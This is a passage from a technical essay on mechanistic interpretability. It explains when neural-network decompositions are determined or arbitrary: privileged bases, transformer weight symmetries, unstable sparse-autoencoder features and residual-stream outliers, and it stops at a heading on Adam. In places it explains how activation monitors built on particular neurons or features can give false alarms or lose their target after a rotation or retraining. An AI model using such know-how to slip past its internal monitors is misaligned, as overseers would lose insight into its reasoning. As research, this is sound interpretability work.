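# When a neural network has no privileged basis: which decompositions are determined and which are arbitrary

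## What is a privileged basis, and what does it mean for a decomposition to be undefined?

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network performs well. The result is like a program without comments or variable names. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares understanding it to turning compiled software back into source code.

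In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) divide the work of interpreting a network into three steps: decompose it into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. They hope the uses will include monitoring AI systems for dangerous reasoning, editing their behaviour and predicting what they will do in new situations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, researchers also want to explain how the parts combine across layers to produce behaviour. Anthropic's interpretability team pursued this programme for years, but Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has recently moved towards nearer-term safety work, including monitors that directly inspect a model's internal activity.

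Sharkey and colleagues ask how best to carve a network "at its joints", which assumes that the network has natural divisions. If many different decompositions fit a network equally well, nothing in the network supports choosing the one a method returns over the others.

### Vectors, neurons and features

A network stores its intermediate results as lists of numbers, called activation vectors. A list of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, so activation vectors have directions and angles between them. A typical layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights and then applies a nonlinear function to each number separately. One common choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the plainest kind of layer, each hidden unit that goes through the nonlinear function is called a neuron.

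Most language models are transformers, which alternate MLP layers with attention layers that move information between positions in the text. Each position has a running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream through one matrix and adds its output back through another, and no nonlinearity acts on the stream itself. Elhage and colleagues concluded from this that, setting aside the normalisation steps, the model behaves exactly as before if the stream is rotated and every matrix connected to it is rotated to match.

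Researchers hope to find features in these vectors, meaning properties of the input that the network represents. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) treat a feature as a direction in activation space. The famous example comes from word embeddings, which assign a vector to each word. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Elhage and colleagues could not settle on a definition of a feature, but they remarked that "cat" and "car" seem like features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" seem like mixtures. The two mixtures span the same plane as the two originals, so we can describe any vector in that plane using either pair, and geometry alone gives no reason to prefer "cat" and "car".

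There may also be more features than dimensions. A space of n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. If most features are absent most of the time, a network can use these extra directions with a little interference between features. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition, and their toy network showed it by arranging five features as a pentagon in two dimensions.

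### Privileged and non-privileged bases

Writing a vector as a list of numbers requires a basis, a set of directions along which to measure it. The same vector has different coordinates in different bases, just as a town has different map references on two grids tilted relative to each other. A rotation here means any change of coordinates that preserves lengths and angles, including reflections. Its matrix R is orthogonal, which means that its inverse is its transpose.

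In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to study the individual coordinates of a word embedding. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix M and the weights that come next by M⁻¹, the coordinates change but the model's outputs stay the same. Such a basis is non-privileged. In many other layers, something about the architecture, usually an activation function that acts on one coordinate at a time, breaks this symmetry and may encourage features to line up with the coordinates. Such a basis is privileged, and they normally use the word "neuron" only for its directions.

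They classify word embeddings and the residual stream as non-privileged, and the neurons of convolutional networks (a standard design for images) and of transformer MLPs as privileged. The 2021 paper had already given a fuller list for transformers, in which only tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations have privileged bases.

Both papers attribute privileged bases to the architecture alone, which turned out to be too narrow. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined evidence that the coordinates of the residual stream are not arbitrary in practice, and tentatively attributed this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. A usable definition therefore has to count a basis as privileged if the architecture, the training procedure or the data distinguishes it from its rotated versions.

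The 2022 paper warns, however, that a privileged basis does not guarantee that features align with it, and that often they do not. Privilege only makes it sensible to ask what a particular neuron means. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) likewise allows that activations may cluster along the privileged directions, avoid them, or show no relation to them.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Superposition became the leading explanation, but it is now disputed. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, attributes the classic cases to more ordinary faults, and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Superposition is a separate problem from the lack of a privileged basis, because it can occur whether or not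 the basis is privileged.

### A two-layer network in numbers

The trouble already shows up in a network with two inputs, two hidden units, two outputs and no nonlinearity. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, use the general form of this example, f(x) = W₂W₁x. Here is a version with numbers, where semicolons separate the rows of a matrix:

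W₁ = [2, 0; 0, 1]  
W₂ = [1, 1; 1, −1]

Suppose the first input, a, measures how French a sentence is, and the second, b, measures how formal it is. Hidden unit 1 computes 2a and hidden unit 2 computes b. Anyone inspecting this network would label unit 1 "French".

Now take the rotation R = [0.6, 0.8; −0.8, 0.6], a turn of about 53 degrees. Apply it after the first layer and undo it before the second:

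RW₁ = [1.2, 0.8; −1.6, 0.6]  
W₂R⁻¹ = [1.4, −0.2; −0.2, −1.4]

The product of the two new matrices is (W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁) = W₂(R⁻¹R)W₁ = W₂W₁, because R⁻¹R is the identity. Both the new product and the original equal [2, 1; 2, −1].

| | Original network | Rotated network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 computes | 2a | 1.2a + 0.8b |
| Hidden unit 2 computes | b | −1.6a + 0.6b |
| Hidden vector for a = 3, b = 1 | (6, 1) | (4.4, −4.2) |
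| Output | (7, 5) | (7, 5) |
| Output with hidden unit 1 set to zero | (1, −1) | (0.84, 5.88) |

The two networks give the same output for every input. But the label "French" fits unit 1 in only one of them, and switching unit 1 off has quite different effects in each. The choice of 53 degrees is also arbitrary. A quarter turn would make unit 1 compute b, so it would be the formality detector. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) shows that in a linear network any invertible matrix can take the place of R, so the possible changes of basis are not limited to rotations.

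Some properties of the hidden layer are still determined. For example, when a sentence becomes more French, the hidden vector moves in the direction (1, 0) in the original network and (0.6, −0.8) in the rotated one. The coordinates differ only because the direction rotated with the rest of the hidden space. Removing the part of the hidden vector that lies along this direction changes the output for a = 3, b = 1 to (1, −1) in both networks. The direction is determined because it is defined by the inputs, whose meaning doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Without a privileged basis, the question "What does hidden unit 1 do?" has no determined answer, because it refers only to an axis.

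If we add a nonlinearity such as ReLU to the hidden units, the second layer can no longer undo the rotation, so the axes matter. For the same input, a = 3, b = 1, ReLU leaves the original hidden vector (6, 1) unchanged, and the output is still (7, 5). In the rotated network, ReLU changes (4.4, −4.2) to (4.4, 0), and the output becomes (6.16, −0.88). We can still make some changes without affecting the output, such as swapping two neurons together with their weights, but we can no longer rotate by any angle we like.

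Brown and colleagues tested whether further training could repair the damage in a small image classifier with 92% accuracy. They applied a random rotation to one layer just before its nonlinearity, froze that layer, retrained all the later ones, and then repeated the process on the next layer. Accuracy fell badly, about as far as if they had left the frozen layers with random weights. So the directions of individual neurons matter in such a network.

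These directions are special, but they are not the only ones that work, and they need not be meaningful. Brown and colleagues also trained pairs of networks from different random starting points and reordered the neurons to match them as closely as possible. At all but the narrowest widths, the matched neurons were less correlated in trained pairs than in untrained pairs.

### Weights, bases and explanations

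Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions fix it uniquely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to interpretability, where an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the stated standards of validity. Similarly, a decomposition is undefined when several decompositions that differ in more than order or sign satisfy a method's criteria equally well. The method still returns one of them, but which one depends on something outside the criteria, often the random seed that sets the starting point.

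This can happen in three ways, and people often run them together.

Many weight settings can compute the same function, as with the two networks in the table. Zhao and colleagues define a symmetry as a transformation g of the weights θ for which f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) on every input x. The orbit of a weight setting is the set of all settings that such transformations can reach from it. An observer cannot tell from inputs and outputs alone which member of the orbit the network has.

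One fixed set of weights can allow many bases. Here nobody touches the network, and the freedom lies in the description. The hidden vector (6, 1) is 6 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), and it is also 4.4 × (0.6, 0.8) − 4.2 × (−0.8, 0.6). Both are exactly true. To choose between descriptions, researchers add a further criterion, and the most popular is sparsity. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller model that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of just a few of them. (With more directions than dimensions, the dictionary is not strictly a basis, but the problem of choice is the same.)

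Sparsity narrows the choice of decomposition but doesn't settle it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Two such SAEs shared 30% of their features on the language model Llama 3 8B, and 42% on the much smaller Pythia 160M.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, got a milder result from 96 SAEs on a layer of GPT-2, where a feature from one run reappeared in another about 75% of the time on average. The gap is not surprising, since their dictionaries were smaller and they required a match only in the direction that a feature adds, whereas Paulo and Belrose also required a match in the weights that detect it. The unstable features almost never reappear individually, but together they fill a region of activation space that does,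 which suggests that each run picks its own axes within a shared region. By their measure, that region takes up around 60% of the available dimensions, so knowing it only weakly constrains the features' directions.

One behaviour can have many explanations, even when the weights and basis are fixed. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in more than one way, such as "either, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network was small enough for them to check every candidate. They found many sub-networks that computed XOR perfectly on their own, each with several consistent interpretations of its neurons. They also tested two candidate algorithms by intervening on the neurons, and both had perfect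 scores in several places in the network.

This apparently happens in language models as well as toy networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) searched Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters for the sub-network behind a behaviour, and found structurally different but interchangeable sub-networks as the inputs varied. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested language models from three families and found that alternative groups of neurons were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and rarer when it was high.

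Solving one of these problems may not help with the others. Choosing one weight setting from each orbit by convention does not make two SAEs produce the same decomposition, and even if they did, we could not use that agreement to choose between two accounts of XOR.

### What an arbitrary direction costs

An arbitrary basis can cause practical problems because people build tools that rely on particular directions. Suppose a monitor on the toy network raises an alarm whenever hidden unit 1 exceeds 3. For a very formal English sentence, with a = 0 and b = 5, the unit's value is 0 in the original network and 4 in the rotated one. The monitor would therefore raise a false alarm on the rotated network, even though both networks behave the same way.

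A good label is evidence that a direction is meaningful, but not that a second training run would find the same direction. One of the features that Paulo and Belrose found in only one of two runs had the label "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", which predicted where the feature was active with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its closest counterpart in the other run responded to fragments inside longer words, often in languages other than English. A monitor built on such a feature might have no matching feature to use after the next training run. Losing such a feature may often do little harm, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features did far less damage than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many. But that result is an average, and a monitor depends on particular features.

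A similar problem affects steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its text, for example to make it more polite. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's behaviour does not uniquely determine a steering vector v. Let J be the matrix that converts small changes in activations into changes in output. If J sends some other vector v₀ to zero, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v + v₀ has the same effect on the output as v. In tests on two language models, they found vectors pointing in nearly opposite directions whose effects on sentiment were almost the same. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because two vectors that both do very little would also pass the test. The algebraic argument does not depend on this result, but it holds only for small changes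 and only where J sends some directions to zero.

How much this matters depends on what the decomposition is for. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic position that an explanation only has to predict or control behaviour, and that several explanations can do so at once. That seems fine for someone who wants a working monitor on one frozen model. It does not work for claims that a model lacks something, because those require a complete list of its features. Some researchers have hoped to make such a list and use it to establish, for example, that a model will never lie. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight.

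## Which changes of basis leave a network's computation unchanged?

A decomposition method usually gives each candidate decomposition D a score C(D) and returns one with the lowest score. Suppose a group of symmetries, such as the rotations, maps candidates to candidates without changing their scores, so that C(gD) = C(D) for every symmetry g. If D* has the lowest score, then so does every gD* in its orbit. So if any g changes D*, more than one decomposition has the lowest score.

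The proof uses no facts about neural networks, so its conclusion holds even with more data or a better optimiser. A method can avoid it only by using a score that the symmetries change or by returning something that they leave unchanged.

Suppose we know only the product W₂W₁ = [2, 1; 2, −1] of the two-layer linear network with the "French" and "formal" inputs, and want to split it back into two layers. If the score is the error in the product, the original pair of matrices and the rotated pair both score zero. If we add the sum of squared weights, both pairs score 9, because rotations preserve lengths. Adding the sum of absolute values instead distinguishes the pairs, since the original scores 7 and the rotated pair 7.4. No rotation of the original scores below 7.

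But a unique answer may not be meaningful. If hidden unit 1 computed a instead of 2a, with W₂ unchanged, the axes turned by 45 degrees would have the lower score, about 5.66 against 6. The hidden units would then compute multiples of "French plus formal" and "formal minus French". Alternatively, we could leave the product unsplit and report only W₂W₁, which is the same for every pair.

Rotating the network and its decomposition together only relabels everything. A problem arises when we can rotate the decomposition alone and get the same score. A score that depends only on the network's outputs stays the same under every symmetry of the weights, so we can use a list of those symmetries to identify in advance what such a score cannot determine.

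### The symmetries of a transformer

| Part of the network | Changes that leave the output the same | What they leave fixed |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU neurons | Reordering; positive rescaling | Each neuron's input and output directions |
| SwiGLU neurons | Reordering; reciprocal scaling of "up" and output weights | Each neuron's gate weights; its other directions up to sign |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Any rotation, after folding in the gains | Lengths and angles |
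| Residual stream with LayerNorm | Any rotation that fixes the all-ones direction, after folding in the gains | Lengths, angles and that direction |
| Query–key pair, no rotary encoding | Any invertible matrix inside the head | The product of the two matrices |
| Query–key pair, rotary encoding | A scaled rotation in each frequency plane | The planes, and the product at each distance |
| Output–value pair | Any invertible matrix inside the head | The product of the two matrices |

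A ReLU neuron multiplies its input by a row of weights w, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by an output vector a. For any positive α, ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z), so we can multiply w (and any bias) by α and divide a by α without changing anything downstream. We can also reorder the neurons, but we cannot rotate them freely, as the French-and-formal example showed. The network's computation therefore determines the neuron's direction but not the scale of its activation.

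Some ReLU networks also have hidden symmetries. The simplest involve a neuron that never switches on, whose weights can change within some range without changing the network's output. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which networks with hidden symmetries became less common as layers got wider and more common as networks got deeper.

Llama models and many others use a gated design called SwiGLU. Each neuron has gate weights g and "up" weights u, and it computes SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The result then multiplies an output vector d. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that multiplying u by a nonzero number c and dividing d by c, with g fixed, leaves the computation unchanged. Since c can be negative, even the sign of a SwiGLU neuron's activation is a convention. *GaugeQuant* (2026) gives two reasons why rotations don't preserve the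 computation: SiLU acts on each coordinate separately, and multiplying two rotated vectors coordinate by coordinate does not give the rotated version of their product.

The residual stream has far more freedom. Elhage and colleagues set the normalisation steps aside when they argued that the stream could rotate, but modern models normalise the stream before every layer, so it matters whether this step permits rotation. RMSNorm, the usual choice, divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The division causes no difficulty, because a rotation Q does not change a vector's length:

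RMSNorm(Qx) = Q RMSNorm(x)

The gains are an obstacle because they stretch particular coordinates. But a gain followed by a weight matrix is equivalent to a single weight matrix, so we can multiply the gains into the next layer's weights and set them all to one. We can then choose any Q that preserves relative lengths, apply it to everything that writes to the stream (including the token embeddings), and undo it in everything that reads from the stream. In exact arithmetic, the output is identical. Without normalisation, Q could be any invertible matrix. Even with this restriction, the rotations of a 4,096-dimensional stream form a family with about 8.4 million free parameters.

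Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. This removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1), so LayerNorm singles out that one direction, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. We can still freely rotate the thousands of dimensions perpendicular to it. Subtracting the mean is linear, so *SliceGPT* (2024) removes even this restriction by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weight matrices, which gives an equivalent network that uses RMSNorm.

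We can change the basis of an attention head's queries and keys without changing its computation. The head scores positions m and n by the dot product of a query W_Qx_m and a key W_Kx_n, which equals x_mᵀW_QᵀW_Kx_n. For any invertible matrix M, we can replace W_K with MW_K and W_Q with M⁻ᵀW_Q, where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of M's inverse. The product W_QᵀW_K becomes W_QᵀM⁻¹MW_K, and M cancels. The softmax preserves this symmetry because it acts only on the scores, not on individual coordinates of the queries or keys. Similarly, the head multiplies a weighted average of value vectors by the output matrix W_O, so W_O and the value matrix W_V affect the result only through their product W_OW_V.

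Most current models complicate this with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair rotates at a different frequency. This puts a matrix R, which depends on the distance between the two tokens, between W_Qᵀ and W_K, so M cancels only if it commutes with R at every distance. The matrices that do so rotate and scale each pair separately. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that, except at exceptional weight settings, the only symmetries of a rotary attention layer are these rotations and scalings, the free choice of M for values, and the reordering of heads. In a head with 128 dimensions, RoPE reduces the query–key freedom from 16,384 parameters to 128.

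RoPE therefore privileges 64 planes but no axes within them. We can ask what a head does in its slowest-turning plane, but the first coordinate of that plane is arbitrary. The output–value pair keeps all 16,384 of its free parameters. Query heads that share a key–value head must also share M.

These free parameters are a small share of the total. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, calculates that half the weights of a single-head attention layer are redundant, but that splitting the layer into H heads reduces the share to 1/(2H), which is under 2% with 32 heads. The freedom is spread over all the weights, and changing M can alter every entry of W_V and W_O, so we can't conclude that 98% of the individual weights are meaningful.

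This affects anyone who ranks parts of a network by the size of their weights or gradients. If we multiply an attention head's W_Q by 10 and divide its W_K by 10, its behavior doesn't change, but the gradient for W_Q becomes ten times smaller and the gradient for W_K ten times larger. *Same Function, Different Gradients* warns that such rescaling can change rankings of heads by gradient size. Products of these matrices are safer to study because the rescaling doesn't change them. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) compares such products to the observable quantities of a physical theory, which are often fewer than its parameters.

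### Rotating real language models

Engineers have used these symmetries to compress full-size language models. *SliceGPT* rotates the residual stream so that its coordinates line up with the activations' principal components, the perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. It then deletes the coordinates with the least variation. The rotation doesn't change the model's output, so any loss in performance comes from the deletion.

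*QuaRot* (2024) uses rotation to store numbers in only four bits. Four bits allow 16 different values, so a few very large coordinates can leave only a handful of those values for the rest. Rotating the vectors spreads the large values across many coordinates. The four-bit version of Llama 2 70B kept 99% of the original's performance on a set of tasks. *SpinQuant* (2024) learns its rotations instead of fixing them in advance. With four-bit weights and eight-bit activations, it scored within 0.1 to 2.5 points of the uncompressed models on common-sense reasoning questions.

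At full precision, rotating the basis leaves the network's computation unchanged. Compression rounds each coordinate separately, so some rotations produce less error than others, and *SpinQuant* learns a rotation that reduces this error. The resulting basis is special for storage, but there is no reason to expect its axes to correspond to concepts.

A company could use the same technique to rotate a model's residual stream before releasing the model, and users would notice no difference in its text. Claims about MLP neurons would still be true, but a careless claim about, say, coordinate 1,415 of the stream would become false. The model's behaviour therefore doesn't depend on the original coordinates, though training may have made some of them unusual. *QuaRot*, for example, needs its rotations because a few coordinates are so large.

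### Geometry can vary even when the function does not

Neuroscientists and machine learning researchers often compare networks in a way that accounts for rotations but not for most other changes of basis. They show a network a set of inputs, record the hidden vector for each one, and take the dot product of every pair of hidden vectors. The resulting table, called a representational similarity matrix, is the same in every rotated version of the network because rotations preserve lengths and angles. If two networks have similar tables, researchers often infer that they compute in similar ways.

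This inference is unsafe because rotations are not the only symmetries. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) showed this for two-layer linear networks in *Not all solutions are created equal*. Any invertible matrix can be applied to the hidden layer of such a network without changing its function, as long as the next layer applies the inverse. Some of these matrices stretch the hidden layer, which changes the dot products. The paper found that neither the function nor the geometry determines the other.

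*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to networks with one nonlinear hidden layer, a harder case because the nonlinearity rules out general stretches and rotations. The paper first lists the symmetries, some of which act on a single neuron, such as rescaling a ReLU neuron or, for an odd function like tanh, flipping the signs of a neuron's input and output weights together.

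Other symmetries exist only when the network has spare neurons. If a group of neurons has identical input weights, their output weights can sum to zero, so the group has no effect, or sum to those of a single neuron, so the group acts as that neuron. Further symmetries depend on the activation function. For ReLU, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so two neurons with inputs z and −z can together produce a linear term, which other neurons can then cancel. The same identity holds for GELU and SiLU.

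All of these reduce to three operations on the hidden layer: adding a feature, duplicating one, and scaling one. Here a feature is the vector v of one neuron's activities over the inputs, and it contributes the matrix vvᵀ to the similarity table. Each operation leaves the network's output unchanged if we set the output weights to compensate. If we duplicate the neuron and give each copy half the original output weights, the contribution doubles. If we scale its activity by α and its output weights by 1/α, the contribution is multiplied by α². If we add a neuron with activities u and output weights of zero, the table gains uuᵀ.

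Theiss and colleagues also give an exact test for whether these symmetries connect two ReLU networks. Because ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2, each neuron adds a linear term and a crease along the boundary where the neuron switches on. Symmetries connect two networks exactly when every crease has the same total strength in both and the remaining linear and constant terms agree. Creases with nonzero total strength are essential, so every network in the orbit must have at least one neuron for each of them, while anything else in the hidden layer is auxiliary.

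Their demonstration uses XOR, where each input is +1 or −1 and the correct output is 1 when the signs differ. They trained 1,000 networks with two hidden ReLU neurons from random starting points, and 296 reached almost zero loss. After removing the effects of reordering and scaling, they found six types of solution in two families. One family depends only on x₂ − x₁ and the other only on x₁ + x₂. Both give the correct output for all four training inputs, but they compute different functions. At (0, 0), which was not a training input, idealised versions of the first family output 0 and those of the second output 1. The families' similarity tables are nearly uncorrelated, as expected for networks that work differently.

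More troublingly, we can make a network from one family look like a member of the other without changing what it computes. The paper's formulas for two of the six types are simple enough that we can do this by hand. The inputs are A = (−1, −1), B = (1, −1), C = (−1, 1) and D = (1, 1). The network in the last column is the difference network plus one neuron copied from the sum network, with its input weights tripled and its output weight set to zero.

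| Pair of inputs | Difference network | Sum network | Difference network with a silent neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A, D | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B, C | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| B, D | 0 | 4 | 36 |
| C, D | 4 | 4 | 40 |
| Correlation with the sum network | −0.03 | 1 | 0.99 |

The last network gives the same output as the difference network on every input, but its hidden geometry almost perfectly matches the sum network's. The table still contains the essential part, but the auxiliary part is much larger.

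For a given function, the range of possible similarity scores grows with the network's width until it reaches a limit, which Theiss and colleagues prove is the same for every function. For typical inputs with at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, a wide enough network can have a correlation as close as we like to 1 or −1 with any reference table, including one recorded from a brain. For 100 test images, 4,949 neurons beyond the minimum are enough.

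These results are theoretical and show only what is possible. Nobody would expect ordinary training to produce a silent neuron tuned to imitate another network. But the results show that a high similarity score cannot establish that two networks share a computation without some assumption about which of the equivalent networks training tends to produce.

Uniqueness returns in many cases if we assume that training picks the weights with the smallest sum of squares. Let p be the length of a neuron's input weights and q the length of its output weights. Rescaling leaves the product s = pq unchanged, and for a fixed s, p² + q² is smallest when p = q, so p² = s. Silent neurons disappear because they add to the sum of squares and contribute nothing to the output. A neuron's share of the similarity table is proportional to p², which now equals s, the strength of its effect on the output, so the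 geometry reflects what the network computes. All six XOR solutions have a unique minimum-norm geometry, which stays the same however many neurons we add. Weight decay, a common training penalty on squared weights, pushes networks toward smaller weights, but the paper doesn't test how close real training gets to the minimum.

Even this rule sometimes fails, and the reason goes back to the symmetry principle. The tent function, max(0, 1 − |x|), rises from zero at x = −1 to a peak at x = 0 and falls back to zero at x = 1. Three ReLU neurons can build it from left to right:

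ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

Replacing x with −x gives a network that builds the tent from right to left. The tent is its own mirror image, so both networks compute the same function, and after rescaling both have the same minimal sum of squares, 4 + 4√2. But their hidden geometries differ, each being the mirror image of the other, so minimizing the sum of squares doesn't determine a single geometry. There are exactly two best geometries with three to five neurons, and infinitely many with six or more, because a network can then mix the two constructions in any proportion.

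The tent is also an exception to a result as summarized in the survey by Zhao and colleagues, that a two-layer ReLU network has no symmetries beyond reordering and positive scaling unless two of its neurons share a boundary. The three neurons here have different boundaries, at −1, 0 and 1, but reordering and positive scaling cannot turn one construction into the other.

Fixing the geometry does not always fix a basis. In a linear network, rotation does not change the sum of squares, which is why it was 9 for both versions of the French-and-formal network. Minimising this sum rules out stretches but still allows every rotation.

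### Token directions as reference points

Individual coordinates of the residual stream may be arbitrary, but we can still compare directions in the stream with the vectors for known tokens. Every token has an embedding, the vector that enters the stream when the model reads that token, and an unembedding, the direction the model uses to score the token as the next word. If we rotate the stream by a matrix Q, these vectors rotate with it, so the dot product between a feature direction d and a token direction e stays the same: (Qd)·(Qe) = d·e. We can therefore measure how strongly a direction points towards "France" without referring to any axes.

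Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, give some reason to expect these landmarks to be useful. They argue that if a model reads a feature through a linear map, the feature must occupy the same subspace in every context, and that the token naming the feature gives its direction. They call this subspace "invariant", meaning the same across contexts, and do not discuss rotation. They tested the idea with descriptions that avoid the name, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In Llama 3 8B, the vector for the correct name was more similar to descriptions of its own class than to those of other classes in 86% to 98% of attention heads, depending on the subject.

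They also used the name vectors as a classifier with no training. The best head in Llama 3 8B identified the right country out of five 83% of the time and the right emotion out of six 52% of the time. The best head in GPT-2 Small scored 38% for countries and 17% for emotions, the latter no better than chance. These figures somewhat overstate performance, since each is the score of the best head tested.

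So names often do point in roughly the right direction, at least in larger models. The theoretical argument is weaker. The proof splits a hidden vector h into a part relevant to the feature and a remainder that the readout w cannot detect, and wrongly states that this split is unique. If w = (1, 0) and h = (3, 1), the relevant part could be (3, 0) or (3, 5), because the readout gives 3 for both. A linear readout fixes the direction that a later layer reads but not the direction that an earlier layer wrote, which is also why Venkatesh and Kurapath could add undetectable vectors to a steering vector. Saurez and colleagues themselves exclude features that work through nonlinear gating, such as those that determine where a head attends.

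Some changes of basis leave a network's computation unchanged but alter the angles between vectors. Inside an attention head, an invertible matrix can stretch the value space as well as rotate it, and the output matrix can undo the stretch exactly. For example, stretching the second coordinate tenfold increases the angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 45 to 84 degrees. The similarities that Saurez and colleagues measured on head outputs are therefore independent of the value basis only if they took the outputs after the output matrix had mapped them back to the residual stream.

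We can add the same vector to every token's unembedding direction without changing a model's predictions, unless the model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, as some do. This changes every token's score by the same amount, which doesn't affect the probabilities that the softmax computes from the scores. A feature's dot product with the "France" direction is therefore arbitrary, but its dot product with the difference between the "France" and "Germany" directions is not.

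With these precautions, token embeddings let two researchers with differently rotated copies of a model check whether they have found the same direction. A large model has over 100,000 tokens and only a few thousand residual stream dimensions, so the embeddings normally span the whole stream, and a direction's dot products with all of them identify it uniquely.

But researchers first have to find a feature's direction, and the dot products alone don't identify it. Every direction in the residual stream has its own list of dot products, whether or not it corresponds to a concept. The list for "cat plus car" is the sum of the lists for "cat" and "car", and it is equally well defined. We could score directions by how well they line up with single tokens, and rotating the decomposition alone would change that score. But this would favour features with one-word names, and many of the features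 that researchers report have none. For example, Paulo and Belrose found a feature for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, which appeared in only one of two training runs.

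## Does training single out directions in the residual stream?

If we can rotate a transformer's residual stream without changing the model's output, the stream's coordinates should look much alike. A feature with an arbitrary direction spreads over all d coordinates and contributes roughly 1/√d of its size to each. But Tim Dettmers found that in large language models a few coordinates hold values up to 20 times larger than any of the others. A large component might well be useful to the model, but in 2023 Elhage and colleagues set out to explain why it should lie along a coordinate axis when any other direction would apparently work equally well.

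### Detecting special axes

They reproduced the effect in a 200-million-parameter model with a 1,280-dimensional stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value somewhere in a batch of test text. That threshold is arbitrary, so they also used kurtosis, a standard measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For the coordinates x of one activation vector, with mean μ:

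kurtosis = average of (x − μ)⁴ ÷ [average of (x − μ)²]²

If the residual stream has no privileged basis, each feature should point in a random direction. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space behave almost like independent Gaussian draws. An activation vector is a sum of such features, and a sum of Gaussians is Gaussian, so its coordinates should have a kurtosis of about 3, the value for a Gaussian distribution. Elhage and colleagues found a far higher kurtosis in the trained model. When they randomly rotated the same activations, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3.

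A single coordinate can have a large effect on this measure. If 1,279 coordinates are Gaussian draws with a typical size of 1 and one more has the value 20, the kurtosis is about 74. So a high value shows that some axes are special, but not that most of them are, let alone that each has a meaning.

Two features of the model's own computation could have caused the outliers. The first was LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean and applies a separate gain to each coordinate. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that skips the subtraction and applies the same gain to every coordinate. The new model performed just as well, and the tails of its activation distribution were, if anything, heavier.

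The second possible explanation was numerical precision. Computers lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a network might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. The researchers tested this by randomly rotating the trained model's weights. The loss was about 3.02 before the rotation, and the change was tiny compared with the differences between random seeds.

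They then trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. In one model every layer used the same rotation, and in the other each connection to the stream had its own. Both learned as well as the original, and in both the stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. But in the rotated coordinates where the layers compute, the heavy tails reappeared when the layers shared a rotation, and only small tails appeared when the rotations were independent. So the outliers seem to form along the axes in which the network stores its weights, and only when many layers share those axes.

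These eliminations left Adam as the strongest suspect, but Elhage and colleagues did not test another optimiser.

### Why Adam depends on the choice of axes

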